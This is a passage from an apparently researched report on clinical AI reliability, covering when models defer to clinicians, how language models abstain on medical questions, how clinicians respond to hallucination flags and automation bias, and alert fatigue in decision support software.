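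CoDoC uses these cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each score. It generally accepts the AI's reading when the score is very low or very high and refers the cases in between to a clinician. Few past cases involve disease, so many cutoffs fit the data equally well. The researchers smoothed the estimates to avoid choosing a cutoff that had worked only by luck.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a 2022 preprint by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, tests CoDoC, which uses an AI's score to decide when to refer a case to clinicians. One test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two people normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. The preprint reports 25% fewer false positives with no loss of detected cancers, and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload. However, its specificities, 96.1% for the human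 readers and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a cut in false positives nearer 20%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no referral rule based on the AI's score could have made a significant difference.

All these results come from simulations on historical data. When CoDoC "referred" a scan, the researchers looked up what the clinician had decided at the time, so they assumed that clinicians would read a scan the same way after an AI had declined it.

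Later work has found smaller gains. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, built a similar system to grade liver scarring. It referred 36 of 192 patients to a radiologist, whose grade was closer than the AI's to the tissue result for 23 of them. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.92, against 0.90 for the AI and 0.91 for the radiologists. At a second hospital, the combination and the radiologists both scored 0.87, but the AI graded about three quarters of the patients, so the benefit there was less work for radiologists.

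### How people judge cases a model has declined

People may do worse on referred cases than their general accuracy suggests, because those cases are hard for people too. Bondi and colleagues gave 198 people photographs that an AI had declined to classify and asked whether each one contained an animal. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's guess was right half the time. Without any information about the AI, participants were right 58.4% of the time, while individual volunteers labelling ordinary images from the same project are about 96% accurate. On images that the AI got wrong, participants who didn't see its guess were right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance.

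Telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the AI's guess lowered their accuracy, mainly because they followed wrong guesses.

Clinicians didn't benefit in the same way from being told that a model was deferring to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether they would treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong predictions.

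| Decisions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that the condition was absent, although they all had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by only 2 points among those who had, so training might help. But that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

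Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the software never showed a wrong prediction in the deferral group. A real detector would miss some, so the experiment favored the software in this respect.

A drop of this size would remove nearly half the benefit of referral in the worked example. If the reviewers were 85% accurate on their own but 78% accurate on cases they knew the model had declined, there would be 84 errors in total instead of 70.

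### Whether language models abstain when they should

A cheaper design has no separate detector and lets the model itself decline to answer. Recent tests suggest that models generally don't decline often enough. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions and allowed five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to abstain. The models still chose a wrong option 53–82% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

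A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. For four of the models, accuracy on unaltered questions fell by only about one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on one question set, but it lost more accuracy on questions that had a right answer.

Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended questions that lacked important details. The models gave specific advice too soon in 73–96% of cases when the question contained no signs of danger, and in 5–36% when it contained some. They seem to respond to signs of danger much more than to missing information. Machcha and colleagues similarly found that, in exam questions, adding an option to abstain increased abstention more than deleting essential facts did. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that models seldom abstained even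 when the question was hidden.

Training probably explains part of this. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes the problem to training that rewards models more for benchmark performance than for recognising their limits. On most exams, a guess can only help. More reasoning may not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average.

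A higher abstention rate isn't necessarily better, though. A model that declined one question in five at random would have a flat risk-coverage curve. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) makes this point and recommends checking whether errors are more common among the cases a model declines, and whether having a physician review those cases helps.

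Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, came closer to such a test. They gave three models 200 partial or complete descriptions of invented patients and let them make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information for half of the descriptions that already contained everything on record.

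Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With three choices, it avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. It also diagnosed some cases it had abstained on before, some correctly and some wrongly. The net changes they report imply 78 correct and 30 wrong diagnoses, so although Qwen deferred more, its accuracy among the cases it diagnosed fell from 77% to 72%.

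### Question-answering systems that refer uncertain cases

Other systems leave the decision to separate software. CHECK, the detection system from Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, compares an answer with a medical database and also looks for statistical signs of hallucination. A person reviews the answer if the two checks disagree or if the database neither supports nor contradicts it.

The second condition alone can create a lot of work. In the test on clinical trials, the database couldn't settle 29% of the answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave from a trial's title, 16% of those it gave from the full record and 2% of those it gave from a prepared summary. For 1,500 answers, that means 435, 240 or 30 referrals. At five minutes each, they would take about 36 hours, 20 hours or two and a half hours, so better source material also reduces the time spent on referrals.

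Kapadia and Masum (2026), in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs*, send risky answers to a second model instead. A specialised medical model answers first, and software calculates five measures of uncertainty. If the risk is high enough, a GPT model adds clinical knowledge to guide a new answer. Their measure of safety improved by up to 38% at the most sensitive threshold, and the system escalated more often on harder question sets.

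This kind of escalation doesn't always save money. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which escalating medical questions based on a model's confidence did not improve cost-efficiency. One likely problem is that wrong answers given with high confidence never reach the stronger model, while right answers given with low confidence do.

The rule for combining two opinions matters too. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated two rules for chest X-rays. Accepting a finding from either the AI or the physician gave a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.0%. Requiring both to agree gave a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 99.5%. The first rule suits detecting a collapsed lung, where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

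### The harm of abstaining

Whether withholding an answer is safe depends on what the patient gets instead. If a doctor is in the next room, $k$ might be 0.05, and under Chow's rule the system withholds an answer with a 20% risk of error. If the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, $k$ might be 0.4, and the same answer is worth giving, with a clear warning. The system can often give part of an answer. For example, if it can't determine which of two conditions a patient has, it may still be able to list the symptoms that require going to hospital at once.

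Abstention can also affect some patients more than others. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The main model's AUROC fell from 0.739 with no abstention to an average of 0.705 across levels of coverage, even though withholding the most uncertain predictions should have improved performance.

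The main cause was poor calibration for conditions that were rare in the data. The models were often confident when they missed a rare condition and uncertain when they identified one correctly, so abstaining removed right answers and kept wrong ones. This problem was not visible in the average calibration error, which was about 2%. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC under abstention to 0.764, although the overall calibration error rose to about 5%.

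The same can happen between medical specialties. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of language models' uncertainty scores depends on the specialty and the type of question.

A hospital can look for this by calculating coverage and risk separately for each group of patients. In the worked example, the model's 800 answers contain 40 errors, a risk of 5%. If 50 of those answers concern patients who speak through an interpreter and 10 of the 50 are wrong, the risk is 20% for them and 4% for everyone else. A lower threshold for that group would catch more errors, but more of those patients would have to wait for a reviewer. If they already wait longer for an interpreter, the hospital may need to reserve some reviewers' time for them.

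## Whether clinicians correct the errors they are shown

Most flags and referrals end with a clinician who has to find and repair the error. The worked examples assumed that readers catch 30% of errors without a detector and repair 60% of the errors it flags. The 30% is a reasonable guess, but there is very little evidence for the 60%.

### What reviewers catch without flags

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department. One group got standard documents assembled from templates, and the other got documents that an open-weight language model drafted and a doctor then reviewed. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

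Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. Unaided, they removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). With so few errors, the true rates could be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but those ranges don't overlap.

The difference makes sense, because a doctor who has just examined a child will notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it looks plausible. For example, if "MS" stands for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but is expanded to "multiple sclerosis", the note still has a real diagnosis in the right place.

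If readers stay as careful as before, the break-even correction rate in this department is 82% for a detector of unsupported statements and 27% for a detector of wrong expansions. The potential harm was small in both cases. Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-drafted instructions about as well as the standard ones.

Doctors caught fewer errors in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

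Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary of the study from epocrates, a medical reference service. This implies that in roughly a quarter of cases, a physician edited the draft but still missed the error. A hospital that uses edits as a sign of careful review would count those cases as successes.

*One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in the output of three AI scribes, cites a vendor's preprint with a similar result. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. But the vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and some of the extra findings could be false positives.

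Closer reading would probably catch more errors, but it could use up the time AI drafts are supposed to save. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Editing AI drafts took about a minute less per discharge summary than writing from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and referrals took longer with AI drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that editing AI replies may take doctors longer than writing their own.

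### A small test of flags on clinicians

Few studies have tested hallucination flags on clinicians. The most direct test, by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *CARE*, involved only three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper.

CARE, a detector for medical summaries, puts a red flag on summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support and a blue flag on important source sentences that the summary seems to leave out. Each clinician reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays, highlighting important content that was missing and editing the summary. The researchers showed flags on 37 summaries, chosen at random.

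| | Summaries without flags | Summaries with flags: flagged errors | Summaries with flags: unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences that clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted | 50% | 67% | 52% |

The paper reports the rates for hallucinations directly, and those for omissions in flagged summaries can be calculated from its other figures. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions in those summaries. Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of all the omissions, of which 38.0 percentage points were omissions CARE had flagged and 22.3 were ones it had missed. They therefore highlighted 67% of the omissions CARE flagged (38.0/56.7) and 52% of those it missed (22.3/43.3).

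The red flags had no visible effect. Clinicians edited hallucinated sentences somewhat more often in summaries with flags (56%, against 47% in summaries without them), but within those summaries they were no more likely to edit a flagged hallucination than an unflagged one. The correction rate was 0.51 for flagged errors and the catch rate was 0.58 for unflagged ones, so the threshold rule from earlier implies that no flag is worth raising.

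The study is too small to support that conclusion. One of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags. The study also used an earlier version of CARE, which seems to have missed most hallucinations. The overall editing rate of 56% fits the separate rates of 51% and 58% only if roughly 30% of the hallucinated sentences were flagged, assuming that the paper pooled all the sentences. The current version flags 83–95% of them. The study also counted any removal or rewriting as an edit, so some of the edits may have been wrong.

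The blue flags did better, but they didn't further reduce omissions in the edited summaries. In GPT-5's check of those summaries, the share of important content left out had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The paper's headline result, a rise in "assisted coverage" of omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%, counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag.

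Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without, which is surprising because each review had about 25 blue flags, and fewer than one in five of those marked a real omission. The clinicians may have dismissed false flags at a glance, or they may have paid little attention to any of the flags. The study didn't record which flags they accepted or rejected.

Other experiments have attached an uncertainty statement to the whole output or changed its tone, neither of which shows the reader which statement is wrong. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes two. Pak and colleagues found that people were modestly better at detecting hallucinations from a polite, hedging chatbot than from a neutral one. Hwang and colleagues found that explaining the possibility of hallucinations made people less likely to accept medical misinformation, especially people who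 like to think hard.

An ongoing trial comes closer to testing flags, because its signal varies from case to case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, run by Lahore University of Management Sciences, began in January 2026 with a planned enrolment of 50. Physicians use ChatGPT-5.1 for clinical decisions. The intervention shows them the model's baseline accuracy and, for each case, a colour-coded confidence signal. The researchers will measure whether the physicians accept fewer wrong recommendations. The registry lists the trial as recruiting, with no results yet.

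### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to look for a problem because the machine gave no warning. With a hallucination detector, readers make an error of commission when they "correct" a true statement because of a false flag, which raises $w$, the rate of spoiled statements. Errors of omission lower $u'$, the catch rate for unflagged errors.

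*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
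|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is more often than most clinical AI, and people who rarely see a mistake may be even less prepared for one.

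Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which gave one group correct suggestions and the other suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those in the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

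In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples, with an AI's help in most conditions, and then another 25 alone. Warning them that the AI makes mistakes reduced their tendency to pick up its bias. But doctors learn to ignore a warning that appears on every output.

Errors of omission are harder to measure because nothing on the screen prompts a response. The extra missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' deferral experiment are consistent with errors of this kind. But in the CARE study, clinicians caught errors the flags missed at least as often as they caught errors in summaries with no flags.

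The CARE result is mildly reassuring, but co-authors taking part in their own experiment are probably more alert than a doctor at the end of a long clinic. A doctor who has used a good detector for months will also have learned that unflagged sentences are nearly always right. Doctors should therefore be more tempted to skim those sentences as the detector improves, and a study with 25 documents per reader can't measure that effect.

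### Showing the source or the likely answer

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader has a 0.9 chance of noticing a flag, 0.8 of taking it seriously, 0.5 of finding the right answer and 0.9 of changing the text. Multiplying these gives a correction rate of 0.324, slightly below the break-even rate of 0.325 in the earlier example.

A flag that also shows the pharmacy record's line about amlodipine should make the second and third steps more likely to succeed. If the chance of each rises to 0.9, the correction rate doubles to about 0.66.

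The CARE study offers some support for this idea. Clinicians responded more to its blue flags, which show the missing content, than to its red flags, which mark a suspicious sentence without giving the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because hallucinations and omissions require different work. CARE also flags the omissions it scores as most important, which clinicians might have noticed anyway. The extra highlights didn't improve the edited summaries, so even showing the missing content may not be enough if clinicians still have to add it separately.

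Proposing a replacement sentence would make the repair easier still but a false flag more dangerous. In the worked example, the detector raises 40 true flags and 95 false ones. If proposed replacements raised the correction rate from 0.60 to 0.75, readers would repair six more errors. That gain would disappear if readers accepted wrong replacements for just over 6% of the false flags, assuming that making a correct statement wrong is as harmful as leaving an error uncorrected. The mammography results suggest that people could accept wrong replacements much more often than that.

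Showing the source passage seems safer than showing a proposed replacement alone, because it gives the reader a way to reject a false flag. If the detector flags "amiodarone" but the pharmacy record beside it lists amiodarone, the doctor can see that the draft was right. In the discharge trial, a flag could have shown the original abbreviation next to its expansion, so the doctor who wrote the abbreviation could check the expansion in a second or two. A trial could test this by comparing three versions of the same flags: bare, with the source passage, and with a proposed replacement.

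### The dispute over clinician oversight

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention.

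The article gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Following the tool's rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and could be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. A doctor who dismisses a hallucination flag may face a similar risk if the software records it.

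The unaided catch rates support the article's main point. If doctors miss two thirds of the errors in AI drafts, their signature is weak evidence that a document is correct.

Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that in five tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease, AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, adding a human to an AI system improved results when the human was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In another study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using it. The article also cites research in which people, especially experts, reject good advice from algorithms, so clinicians can trust software too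 little as well as too much.

Some of the evidence doesn't test how well doctors supervise a model. For example, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. o3 outperformed the doctors, but this doesn't show that a doctor reviewing its answers would make them worse.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study by Song, Park and colleagues, six physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited AI drafts for the same cases. The urgent care journal JUCM reports that the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. So the physicians' editing removed some useful content, though it lowered the score by only about a tenth of a point.

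Critics of Emanuel and colleagues can point out, as epocrates does, that most of the data come from written cases and simulated tasks, and that two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The article itself treats radiology as an exception, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians there. Epocrates also notes that the models in these studies are out of date, but that probably strengthens the case for AI alone, since newer models are better.

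Clinicians in real hospitals also don't accept everything a model writes. Across 384 discharges in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used the AI's text in their final note 57% of the time. Missing details were the main concern.

The meta-analysis used to argue for AI alone also provides the strongest reply to that argument, because a doctor often knows more than the model about a particular patient. A current model may be better than most doctors at recalling how amiodarone interacts with other drugs, but a doctor can ask the patient about drugs missing from their records.

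Hospitals could therefore sort the flags by where the answer is likely to be found. Software or a pharmacist could check a dose against a guideline, leaving doctors with questions about what the patient said or what happened during the visit, where they are best placed to correct errors. That would reduce the load that worries Toro-Tobon and colleagues.

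## Keeping clinicians from ignoring the flags

A clinician who checks every flag in the first week may dismiss most of them by the third month. Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them, especially unhelpful ones. Most of the evidence comes from software that warns doctors about drugs they are prescribing or reminds them about tests and vaccines.

### Why people stop responding

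Clinicians may ignore alerts because they get too many, because too few are right, because the software repeats them for the same patient, or because the alerts give them nothing useful to do. Hospitals need to know which cause they are dealing with, since showing fewer alerts won't help much if most of the remaining ones are wrong.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. It used data on 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. The first explanation is overload, which predicts that clinicians will accept fewer alerts as they receive more of them, as their patients become more complex, and as more of the alerts are uninformative. The second is that clinicians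 get used to alerts, which predicts that they will respond well to a new one at first and then less over time.

The overload explanation fitted the results better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so being busy didn't explain the decline.

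At that rate, adding a reminder can reduce the number clinicians act on. If they get three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, they act on an average of 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14% and they act on 0.56. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't change anyone's alerts, so the true effect of adding a reminder could be smaller.

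About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. The researchers used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. The proxy is imperfect, since a reminder about an overdue vaccine is still correct the second time.

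Clinicians often have a good reason to reject an alert about a drug already in the patient's record. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. From the paper's figures, clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had a previous record of such a drug and 96% when the patient didn't. Overall acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024, so clinicians don't necessarily accept a narrow alert less often over time.

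Other alerts do lose their effect. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In their own data, only one of six new reminders showed an early peak and then a drop. It was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably already received elsewhere by late in the season.

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) tracked one reminder at UCLA through 55,649 visits. The reminder appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and it didn't interrupt the doctor. At first, doctors acted on it in 50–60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then declined gradually over many months.

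| Non-drug alerts the doctor saw in the previous 90 days | Odds of acting on the depression reminder, relative to the lowest group |
|---|---|
| Under 125 | 1.00 |
| 125–333 | 1.12 |
| 334–720 | 0.71 |
| Over 720 | 0.38 |

The alerts a doctor had seen over the past three months mattered more than the other alerts in the same visit. The result held when the researchers adjusted for fixed differences between doctors, so it doesn't just reflect some doctors being less responsive in general. Their listed adjustments don't include the date, though, so some of the decline may come from doctors getting used to this particular reminder.

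Some alerts are useless because of how they are designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that prompts doctors to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists have finished their part, and a suicide-risk alert that gives nurses no action to take. A hallucination flag without a source passage partly shares this fault.

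### What an override rate leaves out

An override means dismissing a warning without doing what it asks. Ancker and colleagues report that the classic review, by van der Sijs and colleagues in 2006, put override rates for drug safety alerts at 49–96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. Even for interactions classed as very severe, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

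Doctors are right to dismiss false alarms, so these override rates are not necessarily as bad as they look. In the worked example with 1,000 drafts, 95 of the 135 flags were false, so a perfect reader would override 70% of the flags.

To find out how many overrides are right, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review a sample. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 such studies, in which the overall share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two types of alert alike, although it needed to cut back the allergy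 alerts and get doctors to pay more attention to the kidney ones.

Even clinicians who override alerts at the highest rates are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and reviewers considered 68% appropriate. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

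Whether an override counts as appropriate depends on the reviewers' criteria. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of drug interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in what each study accepted as a good reason. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was "will monitor", which is hard to assess without checking whether they did.

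Measures of alert fatigue itself are rare. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure, which was the number of alerts. They propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes.

For a hallucination detector, that means tracking how often readers correct the errors that true flags identify. Suppose readers dismiss all 95 false flags in the example and correct the errors behind 24 of the 40 true ones in the first month, but only 16 six months later. The number of corrections has fallen by a third, while the override rate has risen only from 82% to 88%.

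### Removing low-value alerts

The simplest remedy is to switch off unnecessary alerts. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of physicians said they dismissed alerts without reading them. Removing two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, didn't significantly change what doctors prescribed. That suggests the removed alerts were of little use, but it doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining ones.

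Override rates can also fall without anyone behaving differently. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts in 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 in 50, and the override rate will fall to 86% without their paying any more attention. A better test is whether people accept more of the remaining alerts than they did before.

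A few rules often produce most of the alerts. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 very severe alerts, a single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of them. A hospital with a hallucination detector could look for similar causes, such as a standard phrase in its notes that the detector always flags. It could also stop repeat flags. Once a doctor has confirmed that a patient takes amiodarone, the software shouldn't flag the drug in the next draft unless the record has changed. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, also tuned its AI-written warnings.

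### Filtering alerts with AI

AI can select case by case which alerts to show. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware, a machine-learning system that Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared with its older rule-based alerts. MedAware raised close to one-hundredth as many alerts, but they were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing.

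The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, a hundredth as many alerts led to about a twelfth as many changes in total, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the lost changes mattered. MedAware also finds different errors. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts. These studies measured alerts, their validity and prescribing changes. The Boston study's savings of more than $60 per alert were estimated from harm that the alerts might have prevented, not measured in patients.

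Another approach is to train the filter on how each prescriber has responded to past alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found this feasible. But a filter trained on overrides will learn to hide whatever doctors ignore. In Nanji and colleagues' study, it could have hidden the kidney alerts, which doctors were mostly wrong to override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) relies on evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, which is safer.

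Software can also filter AI-written advice before anyone sees it. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a design that suppresses a prediction if its claims fail verification and caps the number of alerts per hospital unit. The design includes a log of what the system suppressed, which it would need so that people could review warnings they never received. It is a plan for reducing alert fatigue, and its effect on alert counts and patients has not been measured.

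### Ranking by severity

With severity tiers, only the most serious problems trigger the most intrusive alerts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* that software at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital flagged 123,914 prescriptions in a year.

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
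|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

Requiring a reason seems to make a large difference, but the levels also covered different problems, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. One dosing rule for a children's nasal spray produced 37% of the prescriptions the system stopped. Without that rule, the overall share would have been 24% instead of 33%.

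The most quoted result in favor of tiered alerts has a similar weakness. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, Paterno and colleagues found that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at a hospital with tiers and 34% at one without. But the top tier was a hard stop that doctors could not override, as Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) explains. The 100% acceptance rate shows that the block worked, but it is little evidence on whether ranking alerts makes people read them.

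### Blocking the action

In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a near-hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. The software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine reports that in the control group a pharmacist intervened, which was the hospitals' usual response.

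Clinicians went at least ten minutes without ordering the drug after 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group and 13.5% in the control group. The ten-minute limit may have favoured the block, since a pharmacist's advice could take longer to work.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that a control group would be unethical. It later stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. None of the four patients was harmed.

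The blocked group had 194 alerts. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have changed the order after about 26 of them, but they did so after 111. The 85 extra changes came with four delays, or one for about every 21 changes. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds those changes prevented, and the trial's main result is a count of orders, not bleeds.

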